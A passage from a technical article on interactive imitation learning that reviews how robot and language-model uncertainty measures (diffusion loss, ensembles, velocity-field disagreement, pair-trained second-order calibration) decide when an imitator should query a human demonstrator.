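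Their solution uses a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a short sequence of actions remains. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so one network can represent a *multimodal demonstrator*, a human who handles the same situation in two or more distinct ways. The designer trains the network by adding noise to a recorded action sequence and having the network predict that noise, or a closely related quantity. The *diffusion loss* is the squared error of this prediction.

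Diff-DAgger reuses this loss as its measure of uncertainty. The robot generates an action sequence, adds fresh noise to it in 512 random ways, and averages the loss. If the average exceeds, for one or two consecutive steps, a chosen percentile of the losses on the training data, the expert takes over and finishes the task. A fork should raise this loss only a little, because moderate noise doesn't hide whether an action sequence heads left or right.

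The simulated tests involved stacking cubes, pushing a T-shaped block into position and plugging in a charger. In one version of the pushing task, two experts took turns, one trained to rotate the block clockwise and the other counterclockwise. One baseline, following EnsembleDAgger, used the action variance of five diffusion policies. The other was ThriftyDAgger, which adds an estimate of risk. For each task, Lee and colleagues trained policies to succeed about half the time, then ran 100 episodes without help and recorded whether each rule would have asked for it.

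For two of the rules, the table gives the shares of failing and successful episodes in which the imitator would have asked the human. It also gives each rule's *F1 score*, which combines the share of failures the rule catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect rule.

| Task | Diff-DAgger asked (failing, successful) | Ensemble asked (failing, successful) | F1 as printed (Diff-DAgger, ensemble, ThriftyDAgger) |
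|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 88%, 23% | 81%, 69% | 0.83, 0.52, 0.54 |
| Pushing, one expert | 83%, 8% | 100%, 89% | 0.88, 0.60, 0.57 |
| Pushing, two experts | 100%, 48% | 29%, 10% | 0.77, 0.58, 0.62 |
| Plugging | 68%, 18% | 22%, 73% | 0.75, 0.14, 0.22 |

The paper seems to have swapped its columns for F1 and accuracy. A rule that catches 29% of failures cannot have an F1 above 0.45, even if it never raises a false alarm, yet the paper lists an F1 of 0.58 for the ensemble with two experts. The 0.42 in the accuracy column is within that limit. Diff-DAgger leads on every task in both columns, but neither column gives the 39% average improvement reported in the abstract.

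The ensemble asked in only 29% of failing episodes when it had two experts to imitate, compared with 100% when it had one, although the circle example suggests that two experts should make it ask too often. Lee and colleagues think the experts' diverging plans raised the action variance in the training data, which made the rule insensitive to unfamiliar situations. This is plausible because they set the threshold at a percentile of the ensemble's scores on the same data.

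The same faulty score can cause too few queries or too many, depending on how common forks are in the data. Suppose forks make up 20% of the recorded situations, scores elsewhere are near zero, and an unfamiliar place would score 0.3. In the left-or-right example, five eighths of visits to a fork score 1.2. Those visits are 12.5% of all the data, so a threshold at the 90th percentile is 1.2. No score exceeds it, so the imitator never asks, even in the unfamiliar place. If forks make up only 5% of the data, the 90th percentile is close to zero, and the imitator asks in the unfamiliar place and at nearly every fork.

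The one- and two-expert tests also used different thresholds, so the second expert may not account for the whole change. With two experts, even Diff-DAgger would have asked in 48% of the episodes that were going to succeed, but the demonstrations it collected were more useful. With camera images as input and the same number of demonstrations, its final policy completed the two-expert pushing task 79% of the time, compared with 71% for plain imitation without queries, 68% for ThriftyDAgger and 59% for the ensemble rule.

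### Familiar actions and known probabilities

A low diffusion loss means that the policy's action resembles what the network learned to produce in similar situations. It is weaker evidence that the network has learned how the demonstrator chooses. Suppose she goes left half the time, but three of her four recorded choices happen to be left. A policy that copies the record goes left three times in four. Both routes are familiar, so the loss is low whichever one the policy takes, and the imitator doesn't ask. The imitator also doesn't ask if its policy has lost the right-hand route altogether, because Diff-DAgger only scores actions that the policy generates.

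This matters little for a robot that only has to get past the obstacle, since either route works. But an imitator that must match her probabilities needs an accurate estimate of how often she takes each route, and the diffusion loss isn't designed to show whether it has one.

The loss may also respond to some kinds of randomness. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that researchers use the denoising loss as a stand-in for the log-probability a policy gives to an action, because the loss is proportional to a bound on that log-probability. The negative log-probability of a policy's own actions, averaged over many draws, is the policy's entropy. So to the extent that the approximation holds, Diff-DAgger is an entropy rule for continuous actions. It works at forks because two narrow routes have little more entropy than one. But if the demonstrator's hand were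 unsteady in a few familiar places, the loss there might stay high enough to trigger queries no matter how much data the robot collected.

*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) uses a related score. Its policy turns noise into actions by *flow matching*, in which a network learns which direction to move at each point along the way. To check a proposed action, the system takes a step back from it towards the noise. An unusually large result suggests that the action is unlike the expert's. The paper sets its cut-off using held-out expert actions, while Diff-DAgger uses the training data. Held-out actions are safer because, if the network has memorised its training examples, a cut-off based on them would make every new situation look strange. The score still measures whether an action is typical of the expert, not how often she takes it.

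Keller and colleagues found that familiarity is also an imperfect guide to performance. They altered robots' camera images, instructions and surroundings, and compared how easily their familiarity score detected each change with how much the change harmed the policy. The two were correlated, but changes that the score detected almost perfectly had effects ranging from a drop of less than 20 percentage points in the success rate to complete failure. Some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

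### Several draws from one policy

Designers also measure the variance of actions sampled from a single policy. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduced a query method called ConformalDAgger and tested it on a robot arm that wiped marker lines off a whiteboard. For an ensemble baseline, which the paper calls an implicit ensemble, three action predictions were drawn from one diffusion policy and their variance was used "to capture the notion of epistemic uncertainty". But all three predictions come from the same network, so their variance estimates the spread of that network's predictions. It can't show what another network that fit the demonstrations equally well would have predicted.

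In the left-or-right example, three samples from a perfect policy include both directions three times in four, while samples from a policy that had wrongly learned that she always goes left would all be the same. In the wiping task, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations varied more as the arm approached the table than while the sponge was on the board. A policy that had learned this pattern would produce its most varied samples during the approach, even if it had learned that part of the task well.

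Wong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *WISER-RL*, use a similar trigger, although their robot hands over to a version of the language model GPT instead of a human. The robot draws eight action sequences from one diffusion policy and measures how similar they are. If *k* is a similarity that falls from 1 for identical sequences towards 0 for distant ones, the score estimates

$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[k(X, X')\big]$$

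where *X* and *X*′ are independent draws. Wong and colleagues note that *V* is zero only when the policy is deterministic. If the policy has perfectly learned a demonstrator who picks among *K* distinct routes with equal probability, two draws match with probability 1/*K*, so *V* is about 1 − 1/*K*. That is 0.5 for two routes, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. The paper examines thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, a robot that had fully learned a human with three routes could go on asking for help where they diverge.

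The trigger worked well in practice. Wong and colleagues ranked recorded episodes by their highest score after smoothing over time. In four sets of simulated household tasks, a failed episode outranked a successful one 79% to 97% of the time. The typical score also fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.6 between the first and ninth rounds of training.

The robot began with a single human demonstration, so much of the spread in its actions probably came from what it hadn't learned. But the fall in the score is hard to interpret. When two successful episodes reach similar-looking situations and continue differently, the training method halves the weight of the slower continuation. This removes alternatives from the data, so the score could fall even if the robot had learned nothing new about when to use each one. The method is also unsuitable for an imitator meant to preserve a human's variety.

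### Comparing the forecasts themselves

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, avoid this error by comparing how two flow-matching policies would continue the same half-finished action. At each intermediate point, the method compares the velocities the two networks predict, then sums the squared differences with more weight on the later steps. This sum, called *velocity-field disagreement* (VFD), estimates the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions. The average divergence over all pairs in an ensemble is approximately an upper bound on the mutual information. Two perfect models of a random human have identical velocity fields, so their VFD is zero even where the human chooses at random between actions.

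VFD was compared with a baseline called Action-L2, which measures the distance between actions drawn independently from the policies. Each method was graded on how well its scores ranked ten household tasks by the robot's success rate, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking and 0 meaning chance.

| Robot policy | VFD | Distance between sampled actions |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| X-VLA | 0.53 | 0.33 |
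| FastWAM | 0.44 | −0.12 |

Keller and colleagues repeated the test with SmolVLA and got 0.75 for VFD and 0.56 for sampled actions. Another baseline, GU, which generates actions from each policy using the same starting noise, got 0.66. Shared noise removes much of the error because two identical policies then produce the same action. A designer who can only compare actions could use shared noise with almost no extra work.

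These results favour comparing distributions, but they don't isolate the effect of familiar forks. Keller and colleagues also ranked the tasks using only the number of demonstrations the policy had trained on. This count scored 0.82, higher than any of the uncertainty measures, so an imitator could use a measure that does well on this test and still ask the human at every fork.

### Candidates that cannot be random

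A designer who compares distributions correctly can still make the same mistake if every candidate is deterministic. Suppose the demonstrator chooses left or right 100 times by tossing a fair coin. The imitator's only candidates are the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of choices, weighted equally.

Each answer eliminates half of the remaining sequences. Half of the sequences that remain predict left next and half predict right, so the forecast always has one bit of entropy. Each sequence gives its own prediction probability 1, so its entropy is zero. The mutual information is therefore one bit at every step, and under the gain rule with η = 1 the imitator asks all 100 times.

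The minimum rule also asks every time, as long as the imitator breaks ties at random. With α = 10⁻⁶, the top set can hold up to a million equally weighted sequences. If both predictions occur among them, each action has a minimum probability of zero and the query probability is 1. (Alphabetical order would be a poor way to break the ties. The first million sequences all begin with the same 80 choices, so the imitator would make those choices without asking.)

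The imitator mistakes each of the human's coin tosses for a fact about the human that it hasn't learned yet. The human's real policy, which is to toss a coin, isn't among the policies the imitator considers, so realizability fails and the proofs that queries become rare don't apply.

The obvious remedy is to add the coin. Give it a prior weight of 1/2 and let the sequences share the other half, so each has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹. After *t* answers, the coin has given her record a probability of 2⁻ᵗ. A share of 2⁻ᵗ of the sequences still fits, whatever the answers were. The posterior weight of the coin is therefore

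$$w(\text{coin}\mid t\text{ answers}) = \frac{\tfrac12\,2^{-t}}{\tfrac12\,2^{-t}+\tfrac12\,2^{-t}} = \frac12$$

Her answers never change it. The forecast is still even, with one bit of entropy, while the average entropy of the candidates is now half a bit, because the coin has one bit and the sequences have none. The mutual information is

$$I = 1 - \Big(\tfrac12\times 1 + \tfrac12\times 0\Big) = \tfrac12 \text{ bit}$$

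at every step, including the last. With η = 1 the imitator asks on half the steps, and with η = 2 it asks on all of them.

The minimum rule behaves very differently because it judges each candidate separately. After *t* answers, each surviving sequence has a weight of 2ᵗ⁻¹⁰¹. The coin is the heaviest candidate, with a weight of 1/2, so the first surviving sequence enters the top set only if

$$2^{\,t-101} \;\ge\; \alpha\left(\tfrac12 + 2^{\,t-101}\right)$$

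For α = 10⁻⁶, this requires at least 81 answers. Until then, the top set contains only the coin, and the query probability is zero.

Without answers the weights never change, so the imitator makes all 100 choices with its own coin and never asks. If it could watch her choose at every step, the sequences that still match her choices would double in weight each time. After 81 answers they would enter the top set and disagree about the next choice, so the imitator would ask on each of the last 19 steps.

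One rule asks half the time or more and the other may never ask, and we couldn't tell from any record of her behaviour which is right. If the imitator assumes she chooses by flipping a fair coin, it gives every possible record of 100 choices a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. It gives the same probability if it assumes she follows a fixed sequence it knows nothing about. Because the predictions are identical, how the imitator divides its uncertainty between randomness and ignorance depends only on the prior weights the designer gave the two descriptions.

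How the designer spreads the other half of the weight also matters. If all of it belongs to the single sequence "always left", both candidates are in the top set. The minimum probabilities are one half for left and zero for right, so the minimum rule asks on half the steps. Her first "right" rules the sequence out, which takes two answers on average if she tosses a coin. If the half is spread over 1,024 sequences, the chance that any still fits after 20 answers is below 0.1%, and the mutual information is zero once none fits. If it is spread over all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, however, it has no effect on the minimum rule, while the gain rule keeps counting it no matter how many answers she gives.

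This suggests that the list should include candidates that can be random, and that the designer should give little combined weight to policies that treat each choice as unrelated to the others. Under such policies, every answer looks informative, although it reveals only one entry in a long table and doesn't help predict any later choice. If the demonstrator did follow one of the sequences, the minimum rule would need an α below 2⁻¹⁰¹ to guarantee anything.

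Neural networks can have the same limitation. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a design for laboratory robots, trains several networks that each output one action and cannot express randomness. The robot performs the average of these actions, and the design uses their variance as its measure of epistemic uncertainty. Its hypothesis is that this variance rises in proportion to the squared prediction error as the robot moves away from the expert's data.

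A random expert could make the networks disagree too little or too much. At a fork that appears often in the data, networks trained on squared error would all average the two routes, as in the obstacle example for EnsembleDAgger, so they would hardly disagree even though every prediction was wrong. But if every situation in the data is slightly different, large networks may memorise her individual random choices and fill the gaps between them differently. They would then disagree even where data are plentiful, much as the deterministic sequences do.

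### When ignorance looks like noise

The opposite error is to treat ignorance as randomness. An ensemble can lead to this error when its members lack data and all give the same uncertain prediction, as the networks in Young's hidden-bit experiment did.

Suppose the demonstrator turns left half the time in the corridors the imitator has seen, but always turns right in one it hasn't. Five networks might all predict even odds in the new corridor, because that is her average elsewhere. Their mutual information is then zero and the minimum rule doesn't trigger a question, so the imitator turns left half the time in a corridor where she never does. A designer who examined the forecasts would conclude that her choice there has one bit of randomness and that the imitator isn't ignorant about it.

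Keller and colleagues found signs of this in a real policy. Before the robot received new demonstrations, its sampled actions varied more on the seven tasks it had no demonstrations for than on the three it had trained on. The entropy of those actions ranked the tasks by number of demonstrations with a correlation of 0.64. Ten rounds later, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation was only 0.21 for entropy, compared with 0.82 for VFD. Entropy had tracked missing data earlier only because the policy happened to vary its actions more on tasks with few or no demonstrations.

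This may also explain why the *WISER-RL* trigger predicted failures so well. A trigger based on the spread of one policy's actions can detect ignorance if the policy becomes more random when it lacks data, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will. The score is low if the policy confidently repeats a familiar movement in a strange situation, and high if it has fully learned to imitate a human who acts randomly.

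Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish the two kinds of spread by their shape in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. They observe that human demonstrators usually choose among a few distinct options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. A policy that has learned the task should produce actions close to one of those options, while a policy that is performing poorly produces actions scattered between them. Variance does not detect this difference well, as a comparison of two policies over the range from −1 to 1 shows. Entropy is measured here over 20 equal bins of that range.

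| Policy's actions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always −1 or +1, equally often | 1 | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 4.3 bits |

Variance is higher for the well-learned fork than for the scattered policy, while entropy is lower. Römer and colleagues therefore sum an estimate of entropy over the steps of a planned action sequence. They acknowledge that this sum can be high even when the robot is succeeding, so their system, FIPER, also requires the situation to be unfamiliar before it predicts a failure.

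FIPER tests familiarity with two networks. One is random and fixed, and the other learns to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The copy is accurate for similar observations and poor for others. FIPER raises an alarm only when both the copying error and the entropy have been high over a short period, so an unsteady demonstrator shouldn't set it off in familiar situations.

An imitator that used this alarm to decide when to ask would still miss two kinds of ignorance. It wouldn't ask in an unfamiliar situation where the policy was confidently wrong, because the entropy would be low. It also wouldn't ask in a familiar situation where it had seen too few answers to know how often the human chose each option. In later tests by Römer and colleagues, the entropy score alone classified episodes as failures or successes with 61% balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance. VFD, which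 needs a second policy, reached 72%.

### What each error looks like in a query log

A designer may be able to spot these errors in a log that records each situation, the forecast, the score that triggered the query and the demonstrator's answer.

| Cause | Where the imitator asks | What her answers do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sampled actions, with a fixed threshold | Repeatedly at the same familiar forks | Vary as the forecast predicted, and leave the forecast and the average score unchanged |
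| Comparing sampled actions, with a threshold taken from data full of forks | Rarely, and mostly at forks if at all | Fit the forecast, while failures occur elsewhere without a query |
| Candidates that cannot be random | At a steady rate, with no connection to how much it has learned | Eliminate many candidates, but the next forecast is as uncertain as before |
| Ignorance treated as noise | Seldom or never in new situations, where the forecast is wide | Are more consistent than the forecast when she does step in, and change it sharply |

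The clearest sign that an imitator is mistaking randomness for ignorance is that it learns nothing from a query and then asks again in the same situation. A single repeat proves little, because learning a probability takes many answers. Queries can also recur because the imitator's networks differ slightly over a choice that hardly matters, such as how to take a bend. Randomness is the cause when the human's answers remain divided even though the imitator's forecast already matches their proportions.

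Keller and colleagues tested how a robot should choose new demonstrations. Each method made 75 requests from a fixed pool and could ask for a demonstration the robot already had. On average, 69 requests brought a new demonstration with VFD, compared with 63 with GU. Their familiarity score never led to a repeat request, but only because it counts one demonstration as nearly complete knowledge, so a lack of repeats doesn't prove that a rule is good.

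Treating ignorance as noise is the hardest error to find this way, because the imitator doesn't ask the human in the cases where it makes that error. The log then has answers for those cases only if the demonstrator intervened without being asked or the designer scheduled some queries regardless of the score.

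## Using repeated answers to separate noise from ignorance

An imitator that sees each of 100 choices once cannot tell whether the demonstrator is tossing a coin or following an unknown fixed sequence. It could tell if she made each choice twice. Her two answers would always match if she followed a fixed sequence, but would differ about half the time if she tossed a fair coin independently for each answer. A single mismatch would rule out every fixed sequence.

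*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model assigns a probability of 50% to each scan in a large group that it can't tell apart. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half of the opinions will be "cast" in either case, however many scans there are. With two independent opinions per scan, ambiguous scans produce all four combinations equally often, while clear ones produce only pairs that agree.

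A 2020 theorem by the statistician Rina Foygel Barber, which Johnson and colleagues discuss, shows the limit of single answers when each situation occurs at most once and the designer assumes nothing about the demonstrator. Any valid confidence interval for her probability of "yes" must then also contain her actual answer, counted as 0 or 1, just as reliably as it contains that probability. If she always tosses a fair coin, a 95% interval has to include both 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time, so it usually rules out nothing. The imitator in the travel agency avoided this problem because all its candidates gave each client and question one fixed probability, so any two answers about the same client counted as repeats.

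### Letting the model see one answer

Johnson and colleagues train a single network on situations that each come with two independent answers. The network predicts the first answer from the situation alone, then predicts the second from the situation and the first answer. The training loss is the sum of the two predictions' logarithmic losses. The researchers call using the first answer "cheating", like a student peeking at someone else's work. A network that already has the demonstrator's true probabilities gains nothing by cheating, because seeing an answer drawn from them can't improve its forecast.

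Turning this into a measurement requires a stronger form of *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, among the situations that get the same forecast, each answer occurs as often as the forecast predicts. This is a weak requirement because a model can meet it by giving the overall average in every situation, as Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench*. A *second-order calibrated* model must also report correctly how much the true probabilities vary among the situations it groups together. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers. Each calibrated forecast of pairs corresponds to exactly one second-order calibrated set of probabilities and covariances.

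For a single action *y*, the reason takes only a few steps. Let *P* be the demonstrator's true probability of *y*, which varies across the lumped situations. The probability that her first answer is *y* is the average of *P*. Her two answers are independent once the situation is fixed, so the probability that both are *y* is the average of *P*². The variance of *P* is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

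$$V(y) = p(y)\,p(y\mid y) - p(y)^2 = p(y)\,\big[p(y\mid y) - p(y)\big]$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the model's forecast, and *p*(*y* | *y*) is its forecast for the second answer when the first was *y*.

| | Forecast of heads or "yes" | Forecast after seeing one | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin with two heads or two tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Vegetarian question, 1/3 or 2/3 equally likely | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.028 |

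*V* is also the average squared error of the model's probability, so it gives a confidence interval. Among situations where *V* is 0.0005, the model's probability is within 0.1 of the true one at least 95% of the time. When *V* is 0.028, the guaranteed margin at the same confidence level is 0.75, which is almost uninformative.

The designer needs pairs only for training. When the imitator is working, it can draw an action, feed that action back in as if the demonstrator had just chosen it, and see how far its probability rises. Johnson and colleagues define the model's confidence in an action as

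$$\text{confidence}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid y)}$$

and prove that, for a calibrated model, the chance of producing an action the demonstrator would never take is at most one minus the average confidence.

Policies A, B and C from the earlier examples show what a query rule based on this ratio would do. Suppose some situations look alike to the imitator, and the demonstrator follows A in 60% of them, B in 39% and C in 1%.

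| Action | Forecast | Forecast after seeing it once | Confidence | Share of situations where she never takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.534 | 0.544 | 0.98 | 1% |
| R | 0.457 | 0.465 | 0.98 | 0% |
| S | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 99% |

An imitator that asked whenever its confidence was below 0.95 would take L or R by itself and ask only after drawing S, which would happen on fewer than one step in a hundred. The minimum rule would ask on nine steps in ten if C were in its top set. The confidence threshold leads to fewer questions because its guarantee is weaker, covering only the average situation of the kind in the training data. It doesn't extend to a client unlike any in that data. In the 1% of situations where C is the true policy, the imitator still picks L about half the time, although the demonstrator never does.

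### Images, digits and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures, each labelled by more than 50 people. The networks had to predict the share of people who would choose each of ten labels. The researchers trained the networks first on other pictures with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested them on the remaining 5,000 pictures. In a harder version, they added classes to make the labels more random, and they scrambled the centre of each picture so that the networks would fit badly.

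The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error, summed over the labels. SNGP is a network design that approximates a Gaussian process.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| SNGP alone | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
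| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than they had on the original pictures. Pair training did not reduce accuracy. On the original pictures, the ensemble and the pair-trained SNGP both named the correct object 94.9% of the time.

A simpler experiment, with one input and yes-or-no answers, showed how a model can become confident while wrong. The true probability of "yes" changed slowly in some places and rapidly in others. After training on a very large number of single answers, an ensemble and a Gaussian process failed to fit the curve near zero and reported little uncertainty there, because their built-in assumptions excluded the true curve. The pair-trained network also fitted badly in places, but its reported uncertainty matched the size of its error.

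The picture test has some limits as evidence for imitators. The networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty for them. Each picture's two training labels were also drawn at random from a pool of more than 50, so a designer with only two answers per situation may get worse results.

In the next test, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch to make true statements about digits of π, such as what the digit is, whether it is even, or how many letters its name has. Early digits came up more often than late ones, so the model learned some and not others. It had learned that digit 236 is an eight, but gave "That's eight" a probability of only 5.7% because many other true replies were possible. Seeing that reply once left the probability almost unchanged at 5.5%. For digit 2506, which the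 model had not learned, the probability of "Sure, that's six" rose from 0.8% to 3.2% after the model saw that reply, giving a confidence of 0.25.

Over the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements was generally a little below the theoretical limit. Filtering by confidence removed false statements at least as well as filtering by probability or grouping replies with the same meaning. Garbled replies were an exception, because their confidence values were in the thousands when the maximum should be 1. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting any reply whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction.

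In their last test, Johnson and colleagues trained an imitator on demonstrations from a version of FrozenLake in which crossing the ice is a shortcut but one random patch is unsafe. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the imitator could see it only half the time. An ordinary imitator would cross at random when the patch was hidden. With a confidence limit of 0.95, this one rejected paths across the lake when it couldn't see the patch and kept to the shore. When it could see the patch, it crossed much as the experts did, though it occasionally rejected safe paths. The researchers call this a proof of concept and illustrate it with sample paths. The method worked because both demonstrations in each pair had the same unsafe patch. If the patch had changed between demonstrations, the first path would not have helped predict the second, and the imitator would have mistaken the experts'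 detours for randomness.

### What two answers leave out

Pairs of answers show the variance of the demonstrator's probabilities but not the rest of their distribution. Suppose there are two groups of situations. In the first, her probability of saying "yes" is 1/3 in half the situations and 2/3 in the other half. In the second, it is exactly 1/2 in eight situations out of nine, and the rest are split evenly between situations where she always says "yes" and situations where she never does. Both groups have an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/36, so pairs of answers look the same in both, and so do triples. But the minimum rule, with each group's probabilities as its candidates, would ask a third of the time in the first group and every time in the second. Sets of four answers differ slightly, with four "yes" answers 10.5% of the time in the first group and 11.1% in the second.

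*Higher-order calibration*, the subject of the X-ray paper, requires a model to output the whole distribution of *P*. Ahdritz and colleagues show that *k* independent answers per situation are enough to estimate the distribution's first *k* moments (the averages of *P*, *P*² and so on), and that the error in approximating the full distribution shrinks as 1/√*k*. However, the number of examples their method needs grows steeply, as the number of possible answers to the power *k*. Two answers per situation are enough if the designer measures randomness by Brier entropy, which depends on how often two independent answers differ. Measuring it by the usual entropy in bits generally requires more answers.

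A designer can also misuse pairs of answers by treating their average as the true probability. If the demonstrator decides by tossing a fair coin, her two answers agree half the time, and their average is then 0 or 1, which has zero entropy. The estimated randomness is therefore half a bit on average instead of one bit, and the designer would mistake the missing half bit for ignorance. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) warns of this bias when there are few answers and recommends corrected estimates.

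Peale and colleagues use repeated answers to decide when a model should consult a more expensive source, such as a human expert. Their system sorts situations into bins by the model's forecast. In each bin, it estimates how much of the expected loss the expert would remove, and consults the expert if that exceeds the cost of asking. If most of the loss would remain even with the expert, it can decline to answer. On artificial data, this clearly beat a rule based on total uncertainty. On CIFAR-10H and two collections of human judgements about sentences, it helped little once the models were calibrated, because the bins with the most randomness also had the most ignorance. Peale and colleagues think the training or the binning caused this, not the data. Either way, a designer should check that randomness and ignorance are not highest in the same situations before paying for second answers.

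Pairs can also correct an existing measure, such as the disagreement in an ensemble. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) adds a little random noise to a model's forecast and its variance estimate, then uses pairs to learn the true average and variance at each value. The remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* with *n* pairs, and the paper proves that no method can achieve a fundamentally faster rate in this setting. For a group with a 50% forecast and a small *V*, a direct estimate of *V* has a standard error of about 0.25/√*n*. A hundred pairs would therefore easily identify the trick coin, but the vegetarian question would need more than 300 for its *V* to be two standard errors above zero.

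*Can we trust our models?* (2026) uses a similar name, *epistemic calibration*, for a different test of models that predict a distribution over probabilities. The test requires only that the average of each predicted distribution match the frequency of the answers across the cases where the model predicts it. A model that mistook every fair coin for a trick coin, equally likely to favor heads or tails, would pass because half of the tosses would still be heads.

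### Language models without paired data

Most text comes without a second independent answer, so Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues tried using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). If a small model is unsure of the next word and the large one is confident, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. For example, a small model may be unsure which country follows "Vänern is the largest lake in" when a large model is confident. Even a large model would be unsure what follows "Vänern is", because there are many good continuations.

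They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to the small model's internal activity, to predict whether its uncertainty came from ignorance or randomness. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the small model and a 65-billion-parameter model as the standard for what was knowable, a probe ranked a randomly chosen knowable word above an unknowable one more than 90% of the time on Wikipedia text, and more than 80% of the time on other material, including computer code. The researchers compared words on which the small model had similar entropy, so the probes weren't just measuring its total uncertainty. But they left borderline cases out of this test and counted any ignorance in the large model as randomness.

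The other method also tests how seeing an earlier answer changes the model's prediction, but without pair training. It gives the model a prompt followed by one of the model's own candidate answers, then the same prompt again, and measures the entropy of the next prediction. It repeats this for several candidates and keeps the lowest entropy. A model that lacks knowledge should tend to copy the answer it has just seen, while a model that knows many answers are possible should not. This method distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty better than chance but less well than the probes. One likely reason is that repeated passages in ordinary text are often copies, so a model may learn to repeat an answer whether or not it was ignorant. Pair training removes that ambiguity because the second answer is, by design, independent of the first.

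### Whose second answer?

A demonstrator who remembers her first answer may repeat it, so her two answers may not be independent. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) extend pair training to continuous answers such as measurements, where the covariance between the two answers measures ignorance about the true average. They prove that if the second answer copies the first, this covariance equals the total variance, which includes randomness as well as ignorance.

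The same happens with yes-or-no answers. Suppose the demonstrator repeats her first answer with probability *r* and otherwise chooses afresh. The measured value is then

$$V_{\text{measured}} = \mathrm{Var}(P) + r\,\mathbb{E}\big[P(1-P)\big]$$

If she tosses a fair coin and repeats herself 40% of the time, the imitator measures 0.1 when the true value is zero. If she always repeats herself (*r* = 1), it measures 0.25, the same as for the trick coin. If she instead avoids giving the same answer twice, the imitator underestimates its ignorance and can even measure a negative value.

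Asking two different people avoids the problem of memory, but it changes what the pair measures. Suppose half of a company's travel agents always choose vegetarian restaurants and the other half never do. Two agents picked at random disagree half the time, as they would if everyone tossed a coin, so *V* is zero. Two answers from the same agent always agree, so *V* is 0.25. Both figures are correct. *V* is zero for two random agents because the imitator has already learned how often agents choose vegetarian restaurants, and 0.25 for a single agent because it hasn't learned whether that agent does.

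With both kinds of pair, the designer can measure the differences between people directly:

$$V_{\text{same person}} - V_{\text{different people}} = \text{average variance of } P \text{ between people in the same situation}$$

For example, if half the agents say "yes" with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, *V* is 0.09 for pairs of answers from the same person and zero for pairs from different people. A dataset with equal numbers of each gives 0.045, which is wrong for both purposes. The people also have to come from a large pool. If the same two experts answer every question in random order and always disagree, *V* is −0.25.

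| What the imitator should match | Suitable answers |
|---|---|
| One person's probabilities | Two from that person, given independently |
| The choice of a random member of a group | One each from two members picked at random |
| What this person wants on this occasion | One is enough, because total uncertainty is the right measure |
| One person's most likely action | Two or more from that person, with a further check on which action leads |

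The last case needs a further check because *V* doesn't show whether the leading action is in doubt. *V* is 1/36 if the probability of "yes" is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, which favour different answers. It is also 1/36 if that probability is equally likely to be 2/3 or 1, which both favour "yes".

CIFAR-10H fits the second row of the table because its labels come from many people. The good results on it don't show that the method would work with two answers from one demonstrator. Dai and colleagues also caution that probabilities estimated from human labels can depend on how researchers collected the labels.

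When both answers come from the same person, a designer could put weeks between the two requests or hide the repeat among other questions, although the person's policy may change in the meantime. Many situations can't be repeated. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient. Similarly, a driver can't take the same bend twice with the same traffic. The designer can replay a recording or use a simulator, as long as everything that influences the person's choice is the same both times. The travel agent who alternates between vegetarian and other restaurants, for example, would give opposite answers on consecutive nights because her choice depends on the previous one.

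## When the human's choice depends on something the imitator cannot see

Once an imitator knows the probabilities of the demonstrator's choices, it can usually sample from them instead of asking her. This goes wrong if her choices look random only because she is responding to something the imitator can't see.

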